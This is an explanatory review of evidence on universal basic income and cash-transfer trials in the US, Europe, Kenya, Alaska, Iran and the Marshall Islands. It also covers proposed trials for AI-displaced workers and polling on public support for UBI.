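Recipients spent the time they gained mostly on leisure, with no measurable increase in childcare, exercise or study. They became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks. Some started one, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine, but not many more than in the comparison group. Recipients were also 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability, perhaps because they saw doctors more often, but this difference had faded by the last survey.

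### Better for a year

In the first year, recipients were happier with their lives, less stressed and better able to afford food. By the second year, the gains in happiness and mental health had disappeared. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients visited hospitals and dentists more often, but found no improvement in their physical health, including in blood tests. The cash had no effect on the health of recipients' children either, although Miller and colleagues found they were more likely to be up to date with their vaccinations.

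Vivalt and colleagues think people got used to the money. Inflation may have contributed, since American prices rose by about 18% over the three years, but $1,000 was still a lot of money to these families at the end. In Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024), Sarah Miller advised governments that want to improve health to "start with the policies that are actually about health".

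A benefit that lasts a year might be enough for someone who loses a job to AI and finds another within that time. The fading of the benefit is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that a permanent payment would keep people content without work. But most of these recipients had work, and the trial measured the effect of extra money on their lives, not how much worse they would have felt with no income.

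### Two readings of the same numbers

Critics of unconditional cash argue that the programme cost $36 million in payments and left recipients working less, with no better jobs, no more degrees and no lasting gain in health. Recipients' partners also cut their hours, which a study of the recipients alone would have missed. The drop in work grew over three years, so it might be larger in a longer programme.

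Supporters focus on the choices the cash allowed people to make. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Gerena (2024), who runs a nonprofit that gives people cash, UpTogether, objects that the press treated the results as proof of negative stereotypes. OpenResearch emphasises "agency" and describes recipients who used the money in different ways. One took a lower-paid job with prospects and was earning close to six figures two years later. Another, who had been working 72 hours a week, stopped to rest and play video games.

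According to *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from the left-leaning think tank the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, recipients in their twenties worked 1.84 fewer hours a week than their counterparts and spent 1.08 more hours in higher education. If so, much of the lost work was an investment. But recipients in their thirties studied slightly less, and researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance. The latest revision finds no significant effect on degrees, even though the estimates are generally larger for younger people. Some recipients may have swapped work for study, but that doesn't explain most of the fall in work.

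Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether leisure counts as a benefit. Economists normally assume that it does. If a cleaner gives up $1,800 of pay for more time off, the time was presumably worth more to them than the pay. Other people mainly lose the tax on those earnings, which is small for low-paid workers. Vivalt and colleagues estimate that each dollar the government spent this way, including lost tax, would give recipients close to a dollar of value. This won't persuade critics who think that adults ought to support themselves if they can, and data on hours worked can't resolve that disagreement.

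### Finland removed the conditions but added little money

The Finnish trial of 2017 and 2018 mainly changed the rules for receiving benefits, though it is often described as a test of giving people more money. The social insurance agency, Kela, picked 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 at random and replaced their basic unemployment benefit with €560 a month, about the same amount. They didn't have to look for work, and they kept the full payment if they found it. The comparison group was everyone else on the same benefit. Participation was compulsory, so the recipients were not just people who liked the idea.

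This trial was nearly the reverse of the American one. Income barely rose for those who stayed unemployed, so there was almost no income effect, but taking a job became much more financially rewarding. Jouko Verho, Kari Hämäläinen and Ohto Kanninen calculated that the effective tax on moving into full-time work fell by 23 percentage points, but they found no significant change in employment in the first year.

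In the second year, recipients worked an average of 78 days, six more than the comparison group. It isn't clear that the basic income caused this, because in January 2018 the government tightened the rules for unemployed people, and the change affected the comparison group more. Recipients also rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8. These ratings come from a survey that only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered, so the happier recipients may have been more willing to answer.

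Finland's results weaken the claim that means tests and job-search rules keep people out of work. They also weaken the claim that unemployed people will stop looking for work unless officials make them. Many participants had been unemployed for a long time, and poor health or outdated skills may have mattered more than the rules or the financial reward for working.

### Germany's recipients kept working and stayed happier

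The German trial, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 and compared them with about 1,580 others. Everyone in both groups was aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had a middling income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month after tax. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen raised the money from donors.

*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that economic theory doesn't predict whether a basic income will raise or lower employment, because a worker who receives one can afford to quit but can also afford to wait for a job worth keeping. The results, published in 2025, showed no fall in work, with both groups averaging about 40 hours a week. Recipients were more likely to change jobs or take up further study, and they saved much of the money. Their gains in mental health and sense of purpose lasted beyond the first year,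 unlike those of the American recipients.

With only 122 recipients, the German trial could have missed a modest fall in employment. If nine in ten people in each group had a job, chance could produce a gap of five points in either direction, which is larger than the effect in Texas and Illinois. The German result is therefore consistent with the American one on work, and it mainly rules out the prediction that large numbers of people would quit.

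The difference in wellbeing is harder to explain. The German recipients had the whole payment to themselves, while the average American household in the OpenResearch trial had three people. The Germans were also less likely to be short of money, so they could save the payment or use it to change their lives. But some of the gap may come from disappointment in the German comparison group, which would make the recipients look happier. People in that group knew they had applied for €1,200 a month and missed out. The Americans had answered a letter that promised "$50 or more", so those who got $50 had less reason to be disappointed.

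### Stockton and Baby's First Years

Stockton, California, began giving 125 residents $500 a month in February 2019 and tracked 200 others for comparison. Residents qualified if they lived in a neighbourhood where incomes were at or below the city's median. In the first year, full-time employment rose from 28% to 40% among recipients and from 32% to 37% in the comparison group. The rise was seven points larger among recipients, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size in groups this small. Supporters still cite the full 12-point rise.

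Stacia West and Amy Castro, who evaluated the scheme, also found that recipients had steadier incomes and less anxiety and depression in the first year. The health gains didn't last through the second year, which coincided with the pandemic. The health gains in the OpenResearch trial also faded after a year, but they came in 2021, so the worst of the pandemic can't explain both declines.

Baby's First Years tested whether money helps young children. Between May 2018 and July 2019, researchers enrolled 1,000 low-income mothers in four American cities soon after they gave birth. They gave 400 of the mothers $333 a month and the other 600 $20 a month for at least six years. The larger payments had no clear effect on whether the mothers worked, although estimates from different years and methods range from a fall of 5.6 percentage points to a rise of 2.9. At age one, babies in the higher-paid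 group seemed to have more of the fast brain activity that some researchers associate with later learning. By age four, they did no better than the other children on measures of brain activity, language, self-control or behaviour.

The extra $313 a month may have been too little to change a child's life much. The families also received it during the pandemic, when the government was sending money to nearly all parents. Older studies of tax credits and food stamps did find that helping poor families improves children's health and later earnings. Some of those benefits appeared only in adulthood, so although the lack of effect at age four is disappointing, benefits could still appear later.

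### When the payment shrinks as earnings rise

The oldest trials tested a negative income tax. The US government ran four between 1968 and 1980, in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. They included about 8,700 people. The payment fell by 30 to 80 cents for each dollar a family earned, which gave people a reason to work less besides the extra income.

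The economist Philip Robins averaged the results in 1985. Husbands cut their yearly hours by about 5%, single mothers by 13% and wives by 21%. The percentage for wives is large partly because many of them worked few hours to begin with. Young people also cut back a lot. In one analysis cited by CBPP, those aged 16 to 21 became 12.6 percentage points less likely to work but 8.8 points more likely to be in school.

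These experiments had serious flaws. People who got little from the scheme tended to drop out, and families could get a larger payment by hiding some of their earnings, which would have exaggerated the fall in work. Early analyses also reported that the payments broke up marriages. That finding did a lot of political damage, and later researchers disputed it. Recipients in OpenResearch's trial were no more likely to divorce.

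A more recent trial in Barcelona shows the same problem with withdrawing benefits. Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos (2025), in *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy*, found that recipients of a generous means-tested payment were 22% less likely to work after two years. The comparable figure for OpenResearch's unconditional payment is about 6%. Poor families in Barcelona differ from those in Dallas, so not all of this gap is due to the means test. But the Barcelona trial varied how fast the payment shrank as people earned more, and a slower withdrawal led to a smaller fall in employment. This is good evidence that a UBI, leaving aside the taxes that fund it, would reduce work among poorer recipients less than a steeply means-tested payment would.

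### Thirty American pilots side by side

Most American pilots have been much smaller than OpenResearch's. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count 122 that began between 2017 and 2025 and together paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. *Right on Time* (2026), from the advocacy group Economic Security Project, counts more than 250 over the past decade. Only 52 of Corinth and Mayhew's 122 have published results for individuals, and 30 of those assigned people at random and reported on employment.

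| Employment effect in the 30 pilots | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Largest fall | −18.9 |
| Median | −0.5 |
| Average | +0.8 |
| Largest rise | +20.0 |
| Average of the four largest pilots | −3.2 |

The average is about zero, but results differ by pilot size. The four pilots with at least 500 recipients, which include more than half of all recipients, average a fall of 3.2 points. This implies that the other 26 average a rise of about 1.4 points.

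The highest and lowest results are probably mostly luck. Half of the 30 pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and on average 37% of participants dropped out. Suppose a pilot starts with 150 people in each group, loses 37% of them, and half of the rest have jobs. Even if the cash had no effect, the results of many such pilots would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 7 percentage points. The actual figure for the 30 pilots is 8.4. A 15-point rise in employment in a single pilot of this size is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of cash.

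The largest pilot, in Los Angeles, gave 3,202 people $1,000 a month for a year, but it lost 55% of its original sample, so its size doesn't guarantee reliable results. Some smaller pilots counted unpaid care at home as employment, which makes the cash's effect on employment look more favorable, although Corinth and Mayhew removed such cases where the reports allowed it. OpenResearch's trial is probably the most reliable because it was large, had low dropout and used payroll records, and it found that the payments led people to work less.

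Across the 30 pilots, there is no visible relationship between the size of the payments and the size of their effects. The payments raised household income by 18% to 87%, and employment didn't fall further where the rise was larger. Size may still matter, because the individual results are so noisy that they could easily hide a real relationship, and pilots that paid more also differed in other ways.

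Employment tends to fall further in pilots whose participants started with higher incomes, though the tendency is slight. In OpenResearch's trial, the reductions were also larger among people above the poverty line. If the pattern is real, trials on poor people underestimate how much a UBI would reduce work among everyone else. A study of American lottery winners also suggests this, because their earnings fell by 52 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income. But recipients in Germany had middling incomes and kept working, which is evidence against the pattern.

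The pandemic affected every pilot in the review. Between March 2020 and March 2021, Congress approved three payments totaling up to $3,200 per adult, and in the second half of 2021 most parents also got a monthly child payment. The comparison groups were therefore receiving cash too, so an extra $500 may have mattered less than in a normal year. Corinth and Mayhew found no pattern by date, but no pilot in their review finished before the pandemic, so they had no normal period for comparison. They advise against relying on even the best pilots to predict the effects of a permanent national payment.

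Both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that takes no official positions. Corinth is a known critic of benefits without work requirements and warned in 2021 that a permanent child payment would lead about 1.5 million parents to stop working. But the review is even-handed, because it reports the average of +0.8 and doesn't lead with the four large pilots, whose results are less favorable to cash.

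The Economic Security Project, which helped to fund Stockton's pilot, concludes instead that cash strengthens employment. Its report, *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), covers more than 40 pilots, including some without random assignment, and also draws on participants' accounts. The organisation reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programmes. But cash could in principle raise full-time work while lowering overall employment. A rise among participants also isn't necessarily an effect of the money. Employment among OpenResearch's recipients rose by 14 points, but it would have risen more without the payment. And even if cash had no effect, about half of all pilots would beat their comparison group by luck.

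Giving low-income Americans $500 to $1,000 a month would therefore most likely reduce employment by perhaps two to five percentage points, with most people working as before. A drop so small does not support the fear that recipients will stop working in large numbers, but it appears too consistently in the better studies for supporters to dismiss it.

### Payments with a link to AI

Technology companies have begun to fund cash programmes. In the San Francisco Bay Area, pilots with money from Google gave people about $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan, one of the *New York Times* reporters who followed some of the recipients, described the results in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). A mother in Santa Cruz, who had a 14-month-old son and was attending community college, was soon supporting her own mother and sister too, who slept on her couch and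 an air mattress. Others took their children to an amusement park for the first time. Tan said that such things "don't show up anywhere in economic data". These stories help explain why recipients value the money, but they can't show how the same families would have managed without it. The recipients also had low incomes and were not engineers or office workers who had lost a job to AI.

The AI Dividend, the small scheme run by the AI Commons Project and What We Will, does enrol such workers. It made its first payments in March 2026. BIEN reports that the organisers began with $300,000, enough for 25 people, and hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026 by pressing the big AI companies to contribute.

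Even the larger sum would be too small to fund a trial that could measure an effect on employment. If 60% of the comparison group had jobs, researchers would need roughly 2,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall of four percentage points. Paying 2,400 displaced workers $1,000 a month for a year would cost about $29 million, which is less than OpenResearch spent on recipients in its trial.

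## What do permanent and community-wide payments show, and what has never been tested?

A 30-year-old who gets $1,000 a month for three years receives $36,000. If the payments continue until age 70, they are worth about $277,000 today, at an interest rate of 3%. People who plan ahead should respond more to the permanent version. They might retire earlier, have another child or train for a career that pays badly at first. But people can also be tempted to take time off while a temporary payment lasts, so a three-year trial could overestimate or underestimate the effects of a permanent one.

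Paying everyone in a place also has effects that a trial on scattered individuals misses. An employer can replace one cleaner who gets cash and quits without raising wages, but if every cleaner in the city gets cash and some quit, the employer may have to pay more, which draws some of them back. Wages could rise even if nobody quits, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, because workers who can afford to leave have more bargaining power. Recipients also spend the money, which creates jobs in local shops, or pushes up prices if the shops can't get more to sell.

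### Alaska's dividend

In the 1970s Alaska's legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters responded by setting up the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties. Since 1982 the state has paid out some of the returns as an equal dividend to residents. Almost anyone who has lived there for a year qualifies, including children, and the money usually arrives in October. The dividend was as low as $331 in 1984 and reached $2,072 in 2015, the year before the governor cut it.

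Nearly every Alaskan gets the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with other people in the state. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) instead compared Alaska up to 2014 with a "synthetic Alaska", much like the synthetic town in the Marienthal study. For employment, this was a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota, with weights chosen to match Alaska's employment, ages, education and industries from 1977 to 1981.

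| Outcome, average for 1982 to 2014 | Alaska minus synthetic Alaska | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 16 and over in work | +0.1 points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share working part-time | +1.8 points | +0.4 to +3.2 |
| Weekly hours of people in work | −0.8 hours | −1.8 to +0.2 |

The extra part-time work was mostly among married women. The data don't show whether people cut their hours or took part-time jobs when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

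Jones and Marinescu expected the dividend to reduce employment slightly. It is worth about $119,000 to an average household over a lifetime, and a study of Swedish lottery winners implies that a windfall of that size would reduce employment by 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think local spending offset much of this. The dividend averaged about $150,000 a year in 2010 dollars for every 100 Alaskans. If people spend half of it, and 69% of that spending stays in the state, local businesses take in about $52,000 more a year. Earlier research suggests that this much spending supports one extra job, which would reduce the fall in employment to 0.7 points.

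The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. The interval for employment runs down to −3.0 points, so employment may have fallen by the full 1.7 points without local spending offsetting any of the loss. Jones and Marinescu also looked separately at industries that sell to customers elsewhere and those that depend on local customers. Employment was 4.8 points lower than in the synthetic state in the first group and unchanged in the second. This would be expected if local spending created jobs, but the synthetic state matched these industries very poorly even before the dividend began.

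Alaska is good evidence that a small permanent payment doesn't cause a large fall in employment, but it is weaker evidence about a bigger one. On the same arithmetic, a dividend four times as large, or about $500 a month in 2010 dollars, would reduce employment by nearly 3 percentage points. The fall would probably be larger if Alaskans paid for the dividend through their taxes. They would spend less, which would cancel much of the gain to local businesses, and they would keep less of each dollar they earned.

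### The Eastern Cherokee and Iran

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, opened a casino in the 1990s and shares part of the profits equally among its members. Randall Akee and colleagues compared Cherokee families with their non-Native neighbours, using a study that had begun following local children before the payments started. At the time, each adult member received about $4,000 a year. The parents worked about as much as before. In the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led children to complete about one more year of school by age 21.

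These payments were larger than Alaska's and had no end date, so the lack of an effect on work is encouraging. But the casino also created jobs nearby, which could have hidden a fall in people's willingness to work. In a region losing jobs to AI, demand for labour would fall instead.

Iran's scheme was far bigger. In December 2010 the government cut subsidies on fuel, electricity and bread, sharply raising their prices, and began paying most of the population cash in compensation. Each person's share was 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, and the payments came to more than a quarter of the median household's income in 2011. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei used surveys that followed the same households over time and found no overall fall in work, although people in their twenties may have worked somewhat less. Some people in services worked more, perhaps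 because the cash helped them expand small businesses.

Unlike Alaskans, Iranians paid for much of the scheme themselves, through higher prices. This makes Iran a useful case, but it also means a typical household's real gain was much smaller than the payment. Some people may have kept working because petrol and bread cost more. The government then left the payment unchanged through years of high inflation, and it lost roughly half its buying power within about three years. Iran therefore never tested a large payment that kept its value.

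### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly runs the longest randomised trial of a basic income, in rural western Kenya. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya*, describe how researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups:

- **Twelve years.** In 44 villages, every adult gets $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for 12 years.
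- **Two years.** In 80 villages, every adult got the same monthly payment for only two years.
- **Lump sum.** In 71 villages, every adult got about $500 in two instalments, two months apart.
- **No payment.** The other 100 villages served as the comparison group.

The payments began in 2018, and researchers surveyed the villages about two years later. By then all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount per adult, but only the twelve-year group expected much more to come. Any difference between the two monthly groups should therefore come from the promise of future payments.

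In the twelve-year villages, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25% and their net revenue nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in small shops. People spent fewer hours working on other people's farms and more in their own businesses, so total work hardly changed. Wages on farms and building sites rose. Prices in nearby markets showed no clear change, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a meaningful rise. Depression fell substantially.

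The two-year payments did much less for local business. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the cost of starting a business. Someone who receives $23 a month and needs $400 of stock to open a shop has to save for many months. Two-year payments are about to end by the time the shop opens, while twelve-year payments leave plenty of time to build it up. People in the twelve-year group were much more likely to join savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the pot.

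A lump sum solves the same problem by paying for the stock immediately. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that lump-sum recipients did best, opening more businesses and earning more from them than the twelve-year group, though the difference between those two groups was small enough to be due to chance. The lump sum improved mental health less, possibly because recipients had put their money at risk and had no more coming. The comparison covers only the first two years. Over the full twelve, the monthly payments add up to almost $3,300 per adult, more than six times the lump sum.

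Two of the researchers, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, but the design was strong and 97% of households answered the main survey. Other studies in poor countries also find that cash doesn't make people work less. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) reports on an analysis of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which found that recipients worked more on average. In *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026), the Oxford economist Dennis Egger estimates that each dollar GiveDirectly gives generates about $2.50 of local economic activity over 30 months, with only small price rises.

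These gains may not carry over to rich countries. Most households in the Kenyan trial had gone hungry in the previous year, and only 13% had a bank account. If people have good business ideas but can't borrow, a little cash can produce a lot of growth. Most American office workers can already borrow, and the $1,000 a month in OpenResearch's trial didn't lead to measurably more new businesses.

### A national payment in the Marshall Islands

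In November 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 42,000 people, began paying every resident citizen roughly $200 a quarter through a scheme called Enra. The government plans to spend $32.5 million on it in fiscal 2027, about 9% of the country's output. Paying American adults $1,000 a month would have a gross cost close to that share of the US economy.

Most of the results so far concern administration. Johnson (2026), in *Enra payments were made at the ECC Gym*, reports that 33,119 people registered for the first payment and 40,610 for the second. The budget was fixed, so each person's payment fell to about $160 until the World Bank added money. Officials also began checking travel records and removed about 410 people from the list, mainly because they had left the country for more than 90 days. Crowds filled shops and restaurants after each payment, but nobody has yet measured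 the effect on jobs, prices or health.

The IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) urged the government to replace the scheme with a more targeted one as soon as it could. Researchers will struggle to settle that dispute by comparing the economy before and after, because other government spending was due to rise in the same year and fuel and food prices jumped. Many islanders also leave for the United States, and Nematova and Ryu, in *Beyond Cash*, treat the effect on migration as an open question. Because the payment ends when people leave, it could persuade some to stay, but it could also help others save for the fare. Most of the money comes from a trust fund set up under an agreement with the United States, so the scheme won't test what happens when a country pays everyone from its own taxes.

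### What these studies leave out

**Enough money to live on.** Alaska's dividend has averaged around $125 a month, which is too little to live on. The Kenyan payment was meant to cover basic needs, but it went to villages where most people farm and few have a salary to give up. Germany's €1,200 a month came closer to a living income for a single person, but recipients knew it would stop after three years. Existing studies therefore probably underestimate how many people would leave work if they could live on the payment permanently. The Swedish lottery study is somewhat reassuring because it found no sign that larger wins had disproportionately large effects, but nine in ten of its winners got $1,400 or less.

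**Recipients who have lost their occupation.** Most people in the cash trials had a job or could hope to get one like their last, so $1,000 a month was extra. A laid-off claims processor who used to take home $3,500 a month would still be $2,500 short, and might not find another job that uses their years of experience. The first few hundred dollars would matter more to this person than to someone with a wage, because the money would go to rent and food. The trials therefore probably underestimate how much the money would help displaced workers, but they could also make a basic income look more adequate than it would be for them.

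**Falling demand for labour.** Suppose 100 people want work and employers have 100 jobs. If a basic income leads four people to stop working, four jobs go unfilled and the economy produces less. Now suppose AI has cut the number of jobs to 90. If four people stop looking for work, the other 96 can still fill all 90 jobs, and the number of jobseekers without work falls from ten to six. The trials would then overstate the economic harm from people choosing not to work, though some harm would remain if the four who left had skills that the other jobseekers lack.

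The same change makes the evidence on local spending less reassuring. In Alaska and Kenya, people spent their cash in businesses that needed workers. If AI systems do more of the work in those businesses, an extra $52,000 of sales may no longer support a job. Economists could be too optimistic if they assume that a UBI would create as many jobs as Alaska's dividend did.

The pandemic showed how the Kenyan payments worked in something like a slump. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients were modestly less likely to be hungry, ill or depressed than people in the comparison villages. But they lost the income gains from their new businesses, because the payments couldn't replace their customers. They could expect business to recover after the pandemic, whereas a translator or call-centre agent replaced by AI might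 not be able to expect their work to return.

Oil revenue funded Alaska's dividend, casino revenue funded the Cherokee payments and donors funded the Kenyan trial, so none of them tested the effects of the taxes a UBI would need. Studies that leave out those taxes make a UBI's effect on employment look better than it would be. They would overstate it less if the tax fell mainly on economic rent from AI.

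People who grow up expecting a basic income may choose different careers from people who start receiving one at 35. They might study for longer, or come to see a life without paid work as normal. Alaska has paid its dividend for long enough that such changes could show up, and the gap in part-time work did grow over time, but the dividend is too small to show what a living income would do. GiveDirectly says that most long-term evidence comes from programmes that attach conditions to the cash, such as keeping children in school. It is preparing a ten-year follow-up of unconditional payments in Kenya.

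### A trial in towns that lose their office jobs

The largest gap is that no trial has given a whole community enough to live on while a major source of its work was disappearing, which is the situation the AI debate is about. Researchers could test this in towns that depend on call centres, insurance processing or similar office work. They would pair towns with similar industries and employment histories, and draw lots to decide which town in each pair got the payment. Every adult already living in the chosen towns would receive $1,500 a month, a little more than the American poverty line for one person, for ten years. People who moved in later would not qualify, as in the Kenyan trial.

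The other towns would keep ordinary unemployment insurance. Researchers would track everyone's work, pay, health and moves, as well as rents and the number of local businesses. They would learn from people who lost office jobs how well the payment replaced a lost occupation, and from everyone else whether cleaners and shop workers earned more and whether landlords took much of the money through higher rents.

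Cost is the obvious obstacle. If employment rates in similar towns ordinarily diverge by about three percentage points, researchers would need around ten towns in each group to have a good chance of detecting a four-point effect. With 5,000 adults in each town, the payments would cost $900 million a year, or $9 billion over the decade. In Kenya, GiveDirectly can pay about 5,000 adults for twelve years for around $16 million because the payments are so small.

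People also have to believe that the payments will last. A new legislature can cancel ten years of payments promised by the last one, as a new government in Ontario cancelled a basic income pilot in 2018. Putting the whole sum in an independent trust at the start would make the promise more credible but the scheme harder to fund. AI also may not replace jobs on the researchers' timetable. If the call centres stayed open, the study would be expensive and would only show how payments affect people who still have jobs.

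A smaller study could begin sooner. Large American employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, so researchers could recruit workers before their last payday and randomly choose who got $1,500 a month on top of the usual benefits. Paying 2,400 people for three years would cost about $130 million. The study would show how displaced workers use the money, but not how wages, rents or local businesses change when everyone gets it.

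Even the $9 billion version couldn't reproduce a nationwide fall in demand for labour. A laid-off worker in one of the towns could still move to a city that was hiring, and taxpayers elsewhere would supply the cash. Neither would be true if AI reduced the need for workers everywhere at once.

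## How many people support it, and why do polls disagree?

American polls since 2025 have put support for a basic income anywhere from 23% to 62%. Data for Progress, a left-leaning research group, reported in July 2026 that 59% of voters would support a UBI funded by a tax on AI companies. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the 62% figure, from a poll that the right-leaning pollster ran with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. But Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, which draws on a Democratic firm's polling, reports that only 17% of people wanted the government to make direct income support its priority in protecting Americans from AI job losses, while 54% preferred creating good-paying jobs. The pollsters asked quite different questions, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

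### Supporting a UBI without putting it first

Data for Progress asked voters about several ways to spend revenue from the same tax. Job training and job creation each got 74% support, expanded unemployment insurance got 70% and a UBI got 59%. Voters could support all four, so the 59% includes people who prefer another option. Blue Rose instead had people choose only one answer.

Suppose 100 voters took part in both polls. Seventeen put income support first and 54 put jobs first. If all of the first group and 42 of the second would accept a UBI funded by AI companies, then 59 voters support a UBI and both polls are right.

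The 17% isn't really a measure of support for a UBI, because Blue Rose described the option as giving people money directly to meet their basic needs, without saying that everyone would get it or that it would come without conditions. Someone who wanted better unemployment benefits could have chosen it.

When a pollster only asks for approval, almost any plan to help workers does well. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports on a survey of just over 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive group. Free training for displaced workers got 84% support, and making companies share productivity gains with their staff got 79%. The least popular idea, an unemployment fund paid for by companies that replace workers with AI, still got 69%. Compared with these results, the 59% for cash in Data for Progress's poll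 is low, and it was the lowest of the four figures that poll reported. Both Data for Progress and Blue Rose therefore found that voters like jobs programmes more than cash. Their polls differ mainly in how unpopular cash appears to be.

Some people on the left share this preference. Semafor reports that Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group that has polled workers about AI, dismissed the idea that a UBI is the answer to AI's economic effects.

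### Was Blue Rose's question fair?

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls the Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document. ITIF is a pro-technology think tank partly funded by technology companies, so it has a stake in the argument too. It accuses Blue Rose of posing false choices. In one question, people had to choose between helping workers, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and helping tech companies innovate, even if that eliminates American jobs. They chose helping workers by 58% to 20%.

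ITIF is right about that question, because someone who wants to help laid-off workers but sees no need to limit profits has no good way to answer it. ITIF's strongest objection is that Blue Rose measured how far political adverts moved people towards the Democrats, and that one of those adverts claimed, without support from any mainstream research, that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

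When Blue Rose asked people to choose between jobs and income support, it called the jobs "good-paying", which makes them attractive by definition, and didn't mention what they would cost or what people would do in them. If it had offered "government jobs at the minimum wage" against "$2,000 a month", the result might have been closer. ITIF also complains that Blue Rose primed people by describing the economy as rigged, but the published question about a rigged economy comes from a December 2025 survey, three months before the one about jobs and income. The question about workers and tech profits was in the same March survey as the jobs question, and could have influenced people if they saw it first.

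Blue Rose's politics don't obviously explain its result, though. The firm advises Democrats on what to say, so it has good reason to find out whether voters dislike an idea that some Democrats favour. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, instead questions the feeling that AI calls for new policies at all.

Heartland's politics explain its number even less, because it opposes a UBI but published the highest figure. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Jack McPherrin, a Heartland researcher, calling it a "stunning development" that 60% of conservatives supported a "socialistic" programme. McPherrin and a colleague then argued in The Western Journal's *AI-Driven Job Loss Is Coming* that a UBI breaks the link between effort and reward and makes dependency normal. Organisations can use a high number to warn conservatives as well as to encourage progressives.

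### An emergency measure or a policy for today

Support was lowest in the poll that described a UBI most plainly. AP-NORC (2025), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 1,121 adults about regular cash for every person "without work requirements or other conditions". 23% favoured the idea, 46% opposed it and 29% did neither. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 32% strongly against and 11% strongly in favour.

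These people probably disliked the lack of conditions on a UBI more than the spending. In the same survey, 54% said the government spends too little on people in need, and 22% said it spends too much. A majority wanted to extend the child tax credit to very low-income families. But 55% wanted working-age adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to prove that they were working or looking for work.

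Rasmussen had polled likely voters less than four months earlier, so a change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. It told respondents that many economists expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs within a decade. It then asked whether, if that happened, they would support taxing big technology companies to give every American enough for "basic necessities like housing, clothes, and food." The question described an emergency, proposed that unpopular companies pay, and did not mention work requirements. A person could consistently support that plan and oppose a UBI now.

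AP-NORC also let people say they were neither for nor against, which reduces support. But even if these people had split evenly, only about 38% would have been in favour. Verasight's *More Americans support Universal Basic Income than oppose it* (2023) reports 60% in favour and 40% against, from a poll that offered no undecided option and did not say who would pay. Verasight asked how much people agreed or disagreed with the federal government implementing a UBI, described only as a "guaranteed income". Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, and others may have imagined a payment for the poor, which is usually more popular. In an older national poll of American voters, only 39% had a favourable view of a UBI, but more than 60% supported $500 or $1,000 a month for adults with below-median incomes.

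The danger of mass job loss may also narrow the gap between the parties. In 2018, 65% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Gallup they favoured a UBI for workers displaced by AI, according to SciPol's *Americans split on universal basic income for workers displaced by AI*. Heartland's 60% among conservatives is far higher, although conservatives and Republicans are not quite the same group, and Heartland asked about a plan that technology companies would pay for. In Blue Rose's forced choice, income support was the first choice of only 21% of Kamala Harris voters and 13% of Donald Trump voters. When Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* let people answer in their own words, the calls for a UBI came mostly from Democrats and younger voters.

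### Who pays

Verasight's *A jobs guarantee funded by high-income taxes has broad support* (2026) directly tested how much support depends on who pays, though for a job guarantee rather than UBI. It found 65% support when the money came from a 5% tax increase on people earning over $200,000. Support was 75% in a parallel version of the survey, which described the same programme but funded it with a tax on incomes over $1 million.

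Support for a UBI falls if respondents think they might have to pay for it. BIEN's *Poll of “Left Agenda” Examines Support for Basic Income* describes an older American study by the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments. At first, 45% of people supported a "base income" and 35% opposed it. When told that tax revenues would fund it, 39% supported it and 50% opposed it. Many people had apparently not thought about where the money would come from, and most of those who then made up their minds opposed the idea.

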